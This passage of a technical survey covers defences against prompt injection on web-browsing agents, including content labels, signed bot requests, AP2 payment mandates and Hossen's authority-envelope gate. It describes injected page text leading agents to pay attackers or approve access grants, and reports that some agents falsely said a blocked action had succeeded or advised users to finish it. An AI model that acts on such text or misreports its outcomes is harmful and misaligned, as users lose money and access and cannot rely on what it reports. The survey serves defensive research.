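| SPIDES | The site, if the user trusts it | Injected text can trigger actions, or private data can leave | The user gets more questions |
| INTACT | Software in the browser | The agent uses a third-party element without a question | The user gets a needless question |

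Trusting an element too much does the most harm in UCM and SPIDES, because the agent reads everything on the page that isn't hidden. According to Iqbal, a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks on UCM from 0 to 6 per cent, close to the 8 per cent for a defence that only warned the model. The same mistake does less harm in INTACT, because an element's text still can't influence decisions about other elements.

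Site operators can best label their users' contributions because they know which parts of their pages contain reviews and comments. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to label GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. Iqbal is less hopeful because operators have been slow to adopt established protections such as Content-Security-Policy. Operators also can't label what a third-party script will write after the page loads.

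When a site doesn't label its content, a model can infer the labels. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of each page without the text, so that injected instructions couldn't influence it. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 7 per cent on Booking.com and about 10 per cent on GitLab. Given what one wrong label did to UCM, those rates are too high for a guarantee.

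*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from such mistakes. Its model decides whether the task needs a button by looking only at the button and the elements that contain it, so a review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision. A separate step labels elements from the top of the page downwards, and no element can get more trust than the one that contains it. Among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages, only 1.2 per cent contained something the agent could click or fill in. Earlier clues, such as a "Reviews" heading, would have alerted the model to most of those, leaving 0.10 per cent. In tests with deceptive pop-ups, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent.

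Software in the browser needs no cooperation from sites, but it can't identify everything that strangers wrote. INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server sends, including customer reviews. A review's text couldn't direct the agent to another button, but if the site let reviewers add links, INTACT would treat those links as the site's own and let the agent click them without the user's confirmation. The page's scripts could also interfere with INTACT, because it runs alongside them, unless browser makers built it into the browser.

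The site's labels and the browser's records therefore cover different gaps, and a browser could use both. Its security would still depend heavily on how it treated unlabelled content. SPIDES treats unlabelled elements on a trusted site as trusted and public. This spares operators from labelling every menu and heading, but if a shop adds a comment box and forgets to label it, the agent will treat strangers' comments as if the shop had written them.

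## Telling the website that an agent is acting and what it may do

Labels on page content stay inside the browser, and the bank that receives a payment never sees them. Several groups are now writing standards that would let an agent or a browser tell the website more. A request could carry three different statements:

- **Identification:** an agent sent this request.
- **Delegation:** this agent acts for this user.
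- **Authorisation:** this user approved this action, with these details.

Suppose the user has asked the agent to pay £40 to a named electricity company. The statements would compare with the agent's request as follows.

| Statement | The agent pays the company | The agent pays the payee from the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sent this request | True | True |
| The agent acts for this user | True | True |
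| The user approved £40 to the electricity company | Matches the request | Doesn't match the request |

Only authorisation gives the bank any information about intent. Identification and delegation have other uses, such as letting the bank ask for extra confirmation whenever an agent is acting, or cut off an agent with a known fault.

### Signed requests from agents

Websites now recognise automated traffic mainly by its network address and by the User-Agent header, in which a program names itself. Neither is reliable, because any program can copy another's User-Agent, and programs on rented cloud computers often share addresses.

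The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has a working group on cryptographic signatures for this purpose. According to its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the work covers search crawlers and other bots, as well as AI agents that use websites on behalf of people. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the group's protocol, which works like this:

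1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent's software puts that address in a header called Signature-Agent and signs parts of the request with a matching private key.
3. The website fetches the public keys from the address, or uses a stored copy, and selects the key that the signature names.
4. The website verifies the signature and checks that it hasn't expired.

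At a minimum, the signature covers

signature = Sign(*k*; host, key address, created, expires, key identifier, tag)

where *k* is the private key and the tag is a fixed label for this protocol. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

Nothing in that list concerns the payment. Until the signature expires, anyone who captures it can attach it to a different request to the same host. A signer can restrict the signature to a particular method and path by signing those too, and to particular form contents by signing a hash of them. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated traffic is GET requests, and because agents would have to delay sending data while they computed the hash.

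Even a signature covering the payee and amount would show only that the agent's software sent exactly those details. The software would sign a payment to an attacker as it would any other. Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't establish whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

The draft mentions that an agent could add a header stating its intent and sign that too. But an agent misled by an attacker would probably state the attacker's payment as its intent. The working group's charter also excludes a shared vocabulary for bots' intents and any method of authenticating the agent's user.

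An unsigned request might come from a person or from an agent whose developer chose not to sign, so a bank can't assume a person sent it.

The charter set April 2026 as the target for submitting the main specifications for approval. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's document was still a working-group draft. It expires in March 2027 unless they update it.

### Agents in the user's own browser

Signing is simplest for an agent that runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can keep the private key. An agent in the user's own browser sends requests from the user's machine. If every copy of the browser contained the same key, someone would probably extract it. A separate key for each user would let websites track people, and Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals. The browser could instead ask the provider to sign each request, but this would add some delay and reveal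 more to the provider about what the user does.

The browser would also have to decide which requests to mark. When an agent clicks the pay button, the bank's own page sends the payment, and the user may have filled in half the form.

Shapira and colleagues propose a simpler "Agent-Origin Protocol", in which agents would identify themselves to websites much as browsers do with the User-Agent header. The message would include the agent's identifier and type. Sites could then ask for extra verification, moderate the agent's posts more strictly, or label them for readers. Shapira and colleagues did not build or test the protocol, and they list it as a remedy for only one of their nine kinds of attack. An unsigned header would also be as easy to fake as the User-Agent.

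Perplexity's Comet provides the clearest public evidence on whether agents in a user's own session identify themselves. Amazon wanted Comet's assistant to send a distinctive User-Agent header, and Perplexity declined, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The header would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

### Credentials that name the agent and the user

OAuth is the web's usual method of delegation. A user who wants a printing service to print private photos could give it the password to the photo site, but the service would then control the whole account. With OAuth, the user's browser goes to a server that handles permissions, the user consents there, and the service receives an access token (Hardt, 2026, *AAuth*). The token gives access to the photos without revealing the password.

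A bank could treat an agent in the same way. It would ask the user whether the agent may make payments, then issue a token for the agent to send instead of the user's session cookie. The agent, which is the deputy in Hardy's terms, would then have its own permission, smaller than the user's. The bank could tell the agent's requests from the user's, set lower limits for the agent, and cancel the token without logging the user out.

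This works only if the agent doesn't also have the user's session, since it could otherwise just use the ordinary payment form.

OAuth permissions also usually name a kind of action, such as reading photos or making payments. A token that permits payments of up to £50 would allow a £40 payment to either the electricity company or an attacker. The bank would know which agent made the payment and on whose behalf, but not which payee the user wanted.

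An agent driving the browser can give consent that the user never intended. In one of Hossen's tests, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but text on that page led the agent to another site, where it approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. Any process for delegating authority to an agent therefore needs an approval step that the agent can't complete.

Work on OAuth for agents is at an early stage. Charter text that the IETF has circulated for its OAuth working group mentions automated agents that act for users and organisations. Two drafts by individuals take different approaches:

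- Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026), in its tenth numbered revision by August, defines a new protocol for agents that need access to a service. It has four modes, which differ mainly in how many parties take part in the decision, and builds on signed HTTP requests.
- Kasselman et al. (2026), in *AI-Auth*, set out to use existing standards as far as possible and to identify the gaps. Their June revision was due to expire on 3 December.

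### Mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further than delegation by having the user approve either a particular purchase or a set of limits on it. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Two of the alliance's working groups are continuing the work. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved as a potential attacker.

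AP2 centers on mandates, which are signed records of what the user approved. Version 0.2 has two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. These two mandates replace the Intent and Cart Mandates of AP2's earlier version.

If the user is present, the purchase goes through these steps:

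1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, which must not use a language model.
3. The trusted surface displays the contents. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details, called the credential provider, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
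5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current order. Its payment processor checks the token and takes the payment.

Let *J* be the merchant's signed record of the order. Both mandates contain the same value,

*h* = hash(*J*)

so an attacker can't use a Payment Mandate for one order to pay for another. With the user present, this gives roughly the same protection as Secure Payment Confirmation. AP2's documentation says that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the procedure.

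Mandates add more when the user is away. In that case, the user signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it signs "closed" mandates containing the exact details. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to present both, so the recipients can compare the agent's choice with the user's limits. The recipients see only the limits relevant to the purchase.

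### The electricity bill as a mandate

Suppose the user wants the agent to pay the £40 bill by card on the electricity company's website. AP2's initial version supports cards, with direct bank transfers planned for later. The open Payment Mandate could look like this:

| Field | Value for this bill | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| vct | mandate.payment.open.1 | The type and version of the mandate |
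| payment.allowed_payees | The electricity company's identifier, name and website | Who may receive the money |
| payment.amount_range | GBP, minimum 4000, maximum 4000 | The amount, in pence |
| payment.allowed_payment_instruments | The user's debit card | Which card the agent may use |
| payment.reference | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Which purchase the payment is for |
| cnf | The agent's public key | Which agent may use the mandate |
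| iat and exp | Now, and one hour from now | When the mandate was created and when it expires |

The open Checkout Mandate would name the company as the only allowed merchant and the bill as the only item, with a quantity of one. The agent later signs a closed Payment Mandate with the actual payee, amount and card, the hash of the order, and a hash that ties it to the open mandate. Let *m* be this closed mandate, and *A* the set of payees that the user allowed. The credential provider issues the payment token only if

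payee(*m*) ∈ *A* and 4000 ≤ amount(*m*) ≤ 4000

and the signatures and every other limit check out. It must also refuse if the mandate contains a type of limit that it doesn't recognise.

If the agent follows the injected text, the closed mandate names the wrong payee. The credential provider then refuses the mandate, so the attacker gets no token. This check doesn't depend on the agent's model resisting the attack. The merchant's check may not help, because the attacker may be the merchant.

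AP2 describes the allowed payee by identifier, name and website, but not by account number, so somebody must make sure that the account receiving the money belongs to the company with that identifier. It leaves the details of particular payment methods to other systems.

### Who signs, and what the user sees

AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate. In the first case, the user has a digital credential from an issuer that merchants and payment companies trust, and a wallet uses it to sign after the user consents. In the second, the company signs with its own key, and the signature shows that the company vouches for the user's consent. This second arrangement is simpler to set up, but every recipient has to decide which agent companies to trust, and the company must keep the key out of the agent's reach.

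The agent drafts the mandate in both arrangements. If it has already read the injected text, the draft may contain the attacker's name, and the trusted surface will display it. The user then has one chance to notice. If they miss it and sign, the mandate would make the wrong payment look properly authorised.

The display must also match what the user signs. One of AP2's examples sends the wallet one object with the merchant's name and the price to show the user, and another with the mandates to sign. A wallet that follows this example should check that the two objects agree, or the user could approve one payment and sign another. Weng's principle of consent integrity would require the wallet to derive the display from the mandate.

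AP2 is less strict about paying twice. The agent's software may present a second purchase under the same open mandate only after receiving a signed rejection of the first. The documentation requires the agent's developer to protect those rejections from the language model. It also suggests, but doesn't require, that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, it would be safer to require the credential provider to keep count, as CELLMATE does in the browser.

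### Mandates with room for an attacker

AP2's documentation describes a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and another who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. These users want the agent to make choices, so their mandates can't specify everything. Injected text could still steer the agent towards a poor product or a dishonest seller while staying within their limits.

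AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to cap the damage, but the cap may be high. A mandate for a monthly electricity bill of up to £100, with 12 payments and no restriction on the payee, could cost the user £1,200. Naming the electricity company as the only payee would keep the money from an attacker, although the agent could still overpay the company. AP2 also has a budget field that limits the total across all payments.

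If the user just says "pay the electricity bill," someone must supply the company's name before the mandate can restrict the payee. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user must confirm it before leaving. A merchant that is unsure about the order can also ask the user to return and approve it. These steps make a vague request precise, but they take attention that the user meant to save by keeping the request vague.

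A mandate also protects the user only if somebody requires it. If a merchant doesn't support mandates, AP2 suggests falling back to a purchase without an agent. But a browser agent can still fill in an ordinary checkout form, and its request will look like the user's own. A bank that wanted mandates for all agent payments would therefore have to recognise agents reliably or require mandates from everyone.

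### Authorising other actions

AP2's fields cover purchases, but its documentation allows others to define new kinds of mandate. For Hossen's billing test, a mandate could name the one web address that the agent may register, though the user would still have to supply that address.

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a general format for agents in finance, commerce and other fields. Kroehl's envelope has three required parts:

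- **Mandate** states what the agent has to do.
- **Constraints** sets limits on its actions.
- **Validity** states how long the authorisation lasts.

For the electricity bill, the mandate would be to make one payment, the constraints would name the company and £40, and the validity might be an hour. Software could check these terms without using a language model to interpret the user's request. The format relies on existing standards for digital identities and signed credentials and isn't tied to one network protocol. It resembles Hossen's proposed "authority envelope", the set of exact actions and parameters that the user's task authorises. Kroehl's version is a document that an agent could carry from one service to another.

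The draft is not an official standard. Kroehl published a 54-page revision on 6 September 2026 and labelled it an independent submission, which is a route for publishing documents outside the IETF's own standards process. However, the IETF's record shows that the draft left that route on 24 July.

### Sites that want to keep agents out

Identifying agents helps a site protect its users from misled agents, but it also helps the site exclude agents altogether. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes a dispute over this in the early discussions of Web Bot Auth. Some participants think sites need more control because bot traffic has grown. Others fear that sites will interfere with people who choose to browse through an agent or an accessibility tool. If sites came to expect every bot to authenticate, new developers might also find it hard to enter the field, which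 would benefit established ones.

Nottingham adds that dividing traffic into bots and humans is probably unhelpful, since some bots work for one user. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early draft from July, explores how bots might authenticate while staying anonymous. Anonymous authentication could help a site manage heavy traffic, but it would be less useful to a bank that wants to know which company's agent made a payment.

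Amazon took this conflict to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity after telling the company that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity's Comet browser of violating its terms of service, making shopping on the site worse and creating privacy risks. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later suspended it while it considered the case.

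On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, applies to AI agents. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's website with the assistant's help and that Perplexity does not access it, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Act or a similar claim under California law.

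The decision rests partly on how Comet works. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court reasoned that the assistant depends on the user's direction and can't operate wholly on its own. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs in a remote browser and works for hours without its user.

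The court also found that an injunction would unnecessarily burden Perplexity and hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. But the ruling came at a preliminary stage, and the case returned to the district court. Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted limits to their holding.

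In the court's view, the agent's request is the user's, which is also how a server treats a request that carries the user's session cookie. This doesn't settle whether the user wanted a particular order. It also doesn't stop Amazon from blocking agents it can recognise, so agent companies still have a reason not to identify themselves. Mandates give merchants a reason to accept agents, because if a user later disputes a purchase, the signed mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user approved.

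## Checking the request against the user's task at the website

A record of what the user approved protects the user only if someone checks the incoming request against it. The website can do this itself, just before carrying out the action. Hossen built such a check for actions that give someone else lasting access to an account, and tested it on agents that had followed injected text.

### Authority tuples and envelopes

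Hossen identifies each of these actions by its authority tuple, the details that determine the action's effect. If a user gives another company's application access to an account, the tuple is (client, account, scope), where the client is the application and the scope is what it may do in the account. If a user registers an address to receive an account's billing events, the tuple contains only the address.

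A task's authority envelope is the set of tuples that the task authorises. It contains one tuple if the user asks the agent to approve one named application for one named account. It is empty if the user asks only for a summary, because that task doesn't authorise granting access.

For a payment, the tuple could be the payee's account and the amount. If the user asks the agent to pay £40 to an electricity company whose account is *P*, the envelope is

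*E* = {(*P*, £40)}

Let *t*(*r*) be the account and amount in a request *r*. The bank then completes *r* only if

*t*(*r*) ∈ *E*

Hossen calls this check the authority envelope gate. It has four steps:

1. **Fix the envelope.** Before the agent opens any page, software works out the envelope from the user's task and gives it to the website's server.
2. **Build the tuple.** When a request arrives, the server collects its details. For an access grant, the server already has a record of which application asked for which account, so it reads those two details there.
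3. **Compare.** The server looks for exactly the same tuple in the envelope.
4. **Complete or reject.** If it finds the tuple, it carries out the action. Otherwise it returns an error page.

Injected text can change the request the agent sends, but it comes too late to change the envelope. For the electricity bill, the bank would respond as follows.

| The user's task | Envelope | Payment to the company | Payment to the payee from the injected text |
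|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £40 to the named company | (*P*, £40) | Completed | Rejected |
| Pay the electricity bill | Empty | Rejected | Rejected |
| Summarise this month's spending | Empty | Rejected | Rejected |

The result in the second row is deliberate. Hossen's gate rejects any action whose details the user left to a web page, even if the page is legitimate. The user then has to repeat the request with the details included. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen. Even if the user names the company, somebody has to find the account *P* before the agent starts.

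### Hossen's experiment

Hossen ran the tests in June 2026 with agents built on Browser Use and running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. A local test server simulated all the websites, gave each its own origin, and treated the agent's browser as the user's logged-in session.

The two scenarios were the summary task that leads to an unwanted access grant and the billing setup task in which a page supplies the address to register. Each injected note was two sentences of ordinary workflow text, and neither note told the agent to ignore its task.

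For comparison, Hossen also ran tasks in which the user named the action and its details, and repeated the attack tasks with a harmless page. The table shows how often the action completed.

| Test | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Injected note, and the task didn't authorise the action | 73 of 73 runs | 0 of 70 runs |
| The task named the action and its details | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
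| Same task as in the attack, with a harmless page | 0 of 19 | 0 of 73 |

Of the 73 successful attacks, 53 were access grants and 20 were registrations. The agents gave approval even though the approval page displayed a scope containing the word "privileged". One version of the page also included an instruction to review the details before approving, but this made no difference.

With the gate in place, the agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, and some tried again after the server refused. The server rejected all 103 of these requests. Because agents can retry, a gate has to work on every attempt, not just the first.

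The zero in the table follows almost directly from the design, because the attack tasks had empty envelopes and the test site offered no other way to complete the action. A gate that refused everything would also have scored zero, but this gate allowed all 73 authorised runs.

### When one detail is wrong

In a harder test, the user asked the agent to approve an application for an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 submitted nothing in eight runs and reported that the accounts didn't match.

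GPT-5.5 could therefore compare the task with the page when the task contained details to compare. But in the summary scenario, where the user had mentioned no account, it approved the access request in all eight undefended runs. This suggests that a model that can spot a wrong payee may still approve a payment when the user never asked for one.

The mismatch test also shows how specific an envelope has to be. If the envelope had contained only the application's name, the gate would have let the wrong account through. Similarly, a bank that checked only the £40 amount would allow the payment to go to any recipient.

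### The same rule as an instruction to the model

Putting the rule in the model's prompt would be much easier than changing websites. Hossen added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt saying that only the user's task could authorise an approval, that page text was untrusted, and that the agent should refuse any grant unrelated to the task. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the instruction. The agent also failed to complete one of ten approvals the user had requested.

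Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction helped. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 7 and 10 successes about one time in five.

The same instruction appeared to work much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. That version named the parties' roles in its web addresses, marked the injected note as untrusted in the page's code, and used standard terms such as "OAuth consent". The model may have relied on these cues, which an attacker would leave out. The two versions differed in several ways, so the test can't show which cue mattered. But a difference as large as 7 versus 1 successful attacks out of 10 would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, so the pages probably affected the result.

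In tests of such instructions, a page that labels the attacker's text can make a weak defence look strong. Hossen recommends using pages without these labels, and counting the requests an agent sends as well as the actions that complete.

### The agent's report can continue the attack

The gate stopped the agents from approving access, but it didn't remove the injected text from what they told their users. In 49 of the 53 runs where the gate blocked an access grant, the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step. In two others, the agent reported that it had approved the access, although the server had refused.

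A user who followed the report's advice would open the genuine approval page and press the button, allowing the attack that the gate had blocked. Most people would trust that advice more than a note on an unfamiliar page because it would come from their own assistant.

The agents reported failures more accurately in the registration scenario, where every report in the blocked attack runs stated that the registration had failed. The registration error page stated that the site couldn't add the address, while the error page for access grants stated only that the site couldn't complete the review. Clearer wording might therefore prevent some false reports. Hossen recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly rather than through the agent's summary.

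### How far the results extend

Each combination of scenario, model and page had only 5 to 10 runs. Five successes in five attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. Each scenario in the main experiment also used a single injected note, so repeated runs measure only how much the agent varies on one page.

On the labelled pages, GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs against Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 against GPT-5.4. The 73 of 73 result therefore applies to a direct note in a prominent place, and newer models would probably follow such a note less often.

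The gate's results depend less on the model, but they do require a correct envelope. The program that extracted envelopes recognised only two forms of task, one for each scenario, and accepted only the application and web host used in the test. Any other wording produced an empty envelope. In some runs, Hossen skipped the extractor and wrote the envelope by hand. The experiment therefore shows that a server can enforce a correct envelope, but not how to obtain one from an ordinary request.

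The test server also received the envelope directly, and the session was already identified as agent-driven. A bank would need a way to recognise such sessions and a channel that page text can't write to. Mandates and similar formats already exist for that channel. The gate compared the scope with the server's own record, not with the user's task. Since applications choose the scope they ask for, a real envelope would have to name the scope too. If another part of the site could achieve the same effect without a gate, an attacker could send the agent there.

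For some actions, the check could run in the browser instead, as it does in CELLMATE. A request to register an address contains that address, so software outside the website can read it. But an approval request may contain little more than a button press, because the application and the account are in the server's records.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separated the effect of such limits from the model's behaviour more precisely. After a model had read injected text, the test recorded its next request and submitted the same request under different permissions. It covered five small models in 128 scenarios with files, calendars, email and payments. The models chose an action outside the user's task 2,054 times. With broad permissions, the service carried out 1,649 of those actions, and the rest failed for other reasons. With permissions limited to the task, it carried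 out none of them, and it never refused a request that the task allowed. But here too, the researcher supplied the correct permissions for each task.

### Matching a task to permissions

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating the user's instructions into structured permissions that a person can review. In the simplest version, these permissions specify only which tools or kinds of action the task needs.

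El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, measured how well a language model can do this. In their design, a trusted intermediary records the user's request before the agent receives it. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, the server that issues permissions uses a model to judge whether the tool suits the task, based on the user's request and the tool's description.

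They tested GPT-4o on tasks that needed one, two or three tools, with equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable tools. The last column of the table is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Unsuitable tools approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | About 7% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | About 10% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | About 13% |

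An agent usually needs all of its tools to finish. If the model approves each needed tool with a probability of 0.57, independently of the others, the chance that it wrongly refuses at least one of three is

1 − 0.57³ ≈ 0.81

El Helou and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks, which is close to this estimate. GPT-4o did better on an existing public dataset whose tasks describe each step more explicitly, making 82 per cent of three-tool decisions correctly. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models should do better on both datasets.

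The researchers picked the unsuitable tools at random, four-fifths of them from the same collection as the right one. An attacker would choose a tool that seemed to fit the task, so the measured approval rates for unsuitable tools may be lower than they would be in an attack.

Even perfect matching would leave the same gap as ordinary OAuth permissions, because an agent permitted to make transfers could pay anyone. IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft standard for tying permissions to an approved task, also leaves a second layer to check individual actions.

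*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can also have several minimal sets of permissions, with no standard rule for choosing between them. For example, an agent could pay an electricity bill by bank transfer or by card on the company's website. Each method needs a permission that the other doesn't, and a mistake would expose the user to different risks depending on the method. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permissions.

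### Extracting the exact details

Models identify the kind of action a user wants more reliably than its exact details. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) had three open-weight models turn 55 requests into "intent certificates", short-lived records of what each request allows. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but got the limits on which resources the agent could use exactly right in only 18 to 58 per cent. For example, a model might correctly record that the user wants to pay a bill but get the payee wrong.

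Zhu and Wang then used the models' certificates to control agents in a test system that holds risky changes as drafts for a person to review. In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the system accepted 40 drafts that the user's request didn't justify, but carried out none of them. Of these, 24 went beyond the request because the certificate's limits were missing or too weak.

Because of this caution, the agents completed none of the 108 legitimate tasks outright, though they produced a usable draft in 36. Zhu and Wang then applied stricter rules to the recorded trials, which eliminated all 40 unjustified drafts but also cut the usable ones from 36 to 15.

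Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further by having each website work out for itself what request to expect. They built their system, PAuth, for agents that call named tools. It works like this:

1. **Sign the task.** The user signs the text of the task, and each website involved receives a copy.
2. **Translate it.** A language model at each website turns the task into a short program in a restricted form. The model sees no web content, so injected text can't reach it.
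3. **Find the expected call.** Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the call to that website, including any conditions.
4. **Sign the results.** When a website returns a value, such as a balance, it signs the value together with a record of how it was produced. Sharma and colleagues call this signed value an "envelope", which is different from Hossen's authority envelope.
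5. **Compare.** The website calculates what each detail of the call should be. If something doesn't match, it asks the user.

One of their examples is a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. Let *b* be the balance, signed by Citi. Chase accepts the payment without asking only if

*b* > 1000 and amount = *b*/4

and Citi is the payee. With a balance of $1,200, Chase would accept $300, but would ask the user about $301 or about any other payee. A fixed set of tuples couldn't express this, because nobody knows the amount when the task starts.

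Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls they had altered, for example by changing a payee or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped every altered call by having the website ask the user, so this result assumes that the user reads the question. PAuth completed 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere. After the researchers rewrote those tasks to include the details, PAuth completed all 100.

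The translation itself seems to have worked well. Two of the authors checked the rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors. But most of the tasks were clear and self-contained, and a true error rate of about 3 per cent could still produce no errors in 100 tasks.

If the user asks for the electricity bill to be paid without naming a payee, PAuth would prompt the user about the payment, whereas Hossen's gate would reject it. The agent can avoid this prompt by filling in the payee and asking the user to sign the revised task. As with AP2's mandates, that payee may come from the injected text. PAuth highlights the added detail but relies on the user to review every task carefully before signing it.

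PAuth also reveals the whole task to every website involved. If a user asked an agent to pay a clinic and then email a relative, the bank would learn about the email. An ordinary payment form has no place for signed values from other websites, so a bank would have to change its form before it could check amounts calculated by a browser agent.

### Which way the errors fall

A wrong envelope can block something the user wanted or allow something the user didn't. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always cause extra questions, because an attacker's payment would get through only if it happened to match the faulty rule. This is convincing for a wrong account number, but less so when the translation leaves out a condition, since the rule then allows more than the user intended and an attacker's payment can get through without a chance match.

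Language models do make that kind of mistake. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined access rules that models had written directly from descriptions. The necessary condition was missing from 60 per cent of the rules that should have depended on who owned something, and from 44 per cent of those that should have depended on its status. In another typical error, a rule meant to give access only to the nurse assigned to a patient gave it to every nurse.

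PAuth's format gives some protection, because a rule must contain an expression for every detail of the call, including the payee. But a spending limit is a separate condition, so the model could omit it and still produce a valid rule. A translation can also be looser than the request. In one published example, the user wants to refund 10.00 to a friend, and the rule picks the sender of the first recent payment of that amount. If someone else had also sent 10.00, the refund could go to the wrong person.

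### A credential for a single action

Hossen's gate leaves the agent with the user's whole session and adds a list of allowed actions at one point on the website. Hardy's remedy was to give the deputy a capability, which here would be a credential that works only for the one action.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats lists and capabilities as two views of the same permissions. The resource stores a list of who may do what, while the agent holds a capability that records what its holder may do. The proposed token names the agent, the party granting permission, the target, and the limits, and the grantor signs it. An agent that passes part of its work to another can issue a narrower token linked to its own.

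*Insuring Every Action* (2026) uses a much more specific credential, a token that contains an expiry time and a hash of one exact action. The model can propose an action, but it can't create a token and never receives the login details for the service that carries the action out. The token also contains a hash of the information on which the decision was based. If that information changes before the agent uses the token, the system has to reconsider the action. This would help when the user's consent is out of date, for example because the account behind a saved payee has changed.

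For the electricity bill, the two methods compare as follows.

| | List at the bank | Credential for one payment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | The user's session | Permission to pay £40 to *P* |
| What the bank must do | Recognise the agent's session and obtain its envelope | Check the credential and refuse other payments by the agent |
| Parts of the site without the check | The agent can still act there as the user | The agent has no permission there, unless it also has the session |
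| Risk of paying twice | The same payment matches the list again | The issuer may create a second credential |

The last row matters because a plain set of tuples doesn't record what the agent has already done. In a pilot for Hagverdiyev's study, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the fixed permissions allowed both. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a credential that works only once may not solve this.

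Suppose the bank makes the £40 payment but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent treats the payment as failed and asks for permission again. An issuer that records only that the first credential has been used will create a new one for the same approval. The company then receives £80, even though no attacker is involved and each credential is used only once.

Xu and colleagues ran models from three families through 10,152 cases in which the outcome of an action was uncertain, and the agents repeated the request in 39.8 per cent of them. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost, 46 per cent after a timeout, 31 per cent after an ambiguous reply, and 24 per cent when another agent took over or the agent restarted.

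The solution is for the server to keep a permanent record of each approval. Let *b* be the number of times that the user approved the action, which is one for the electricity bill. Xu and colleagues require

issued ≤ *b*, started ≤ *b*, completed ≤ *b*

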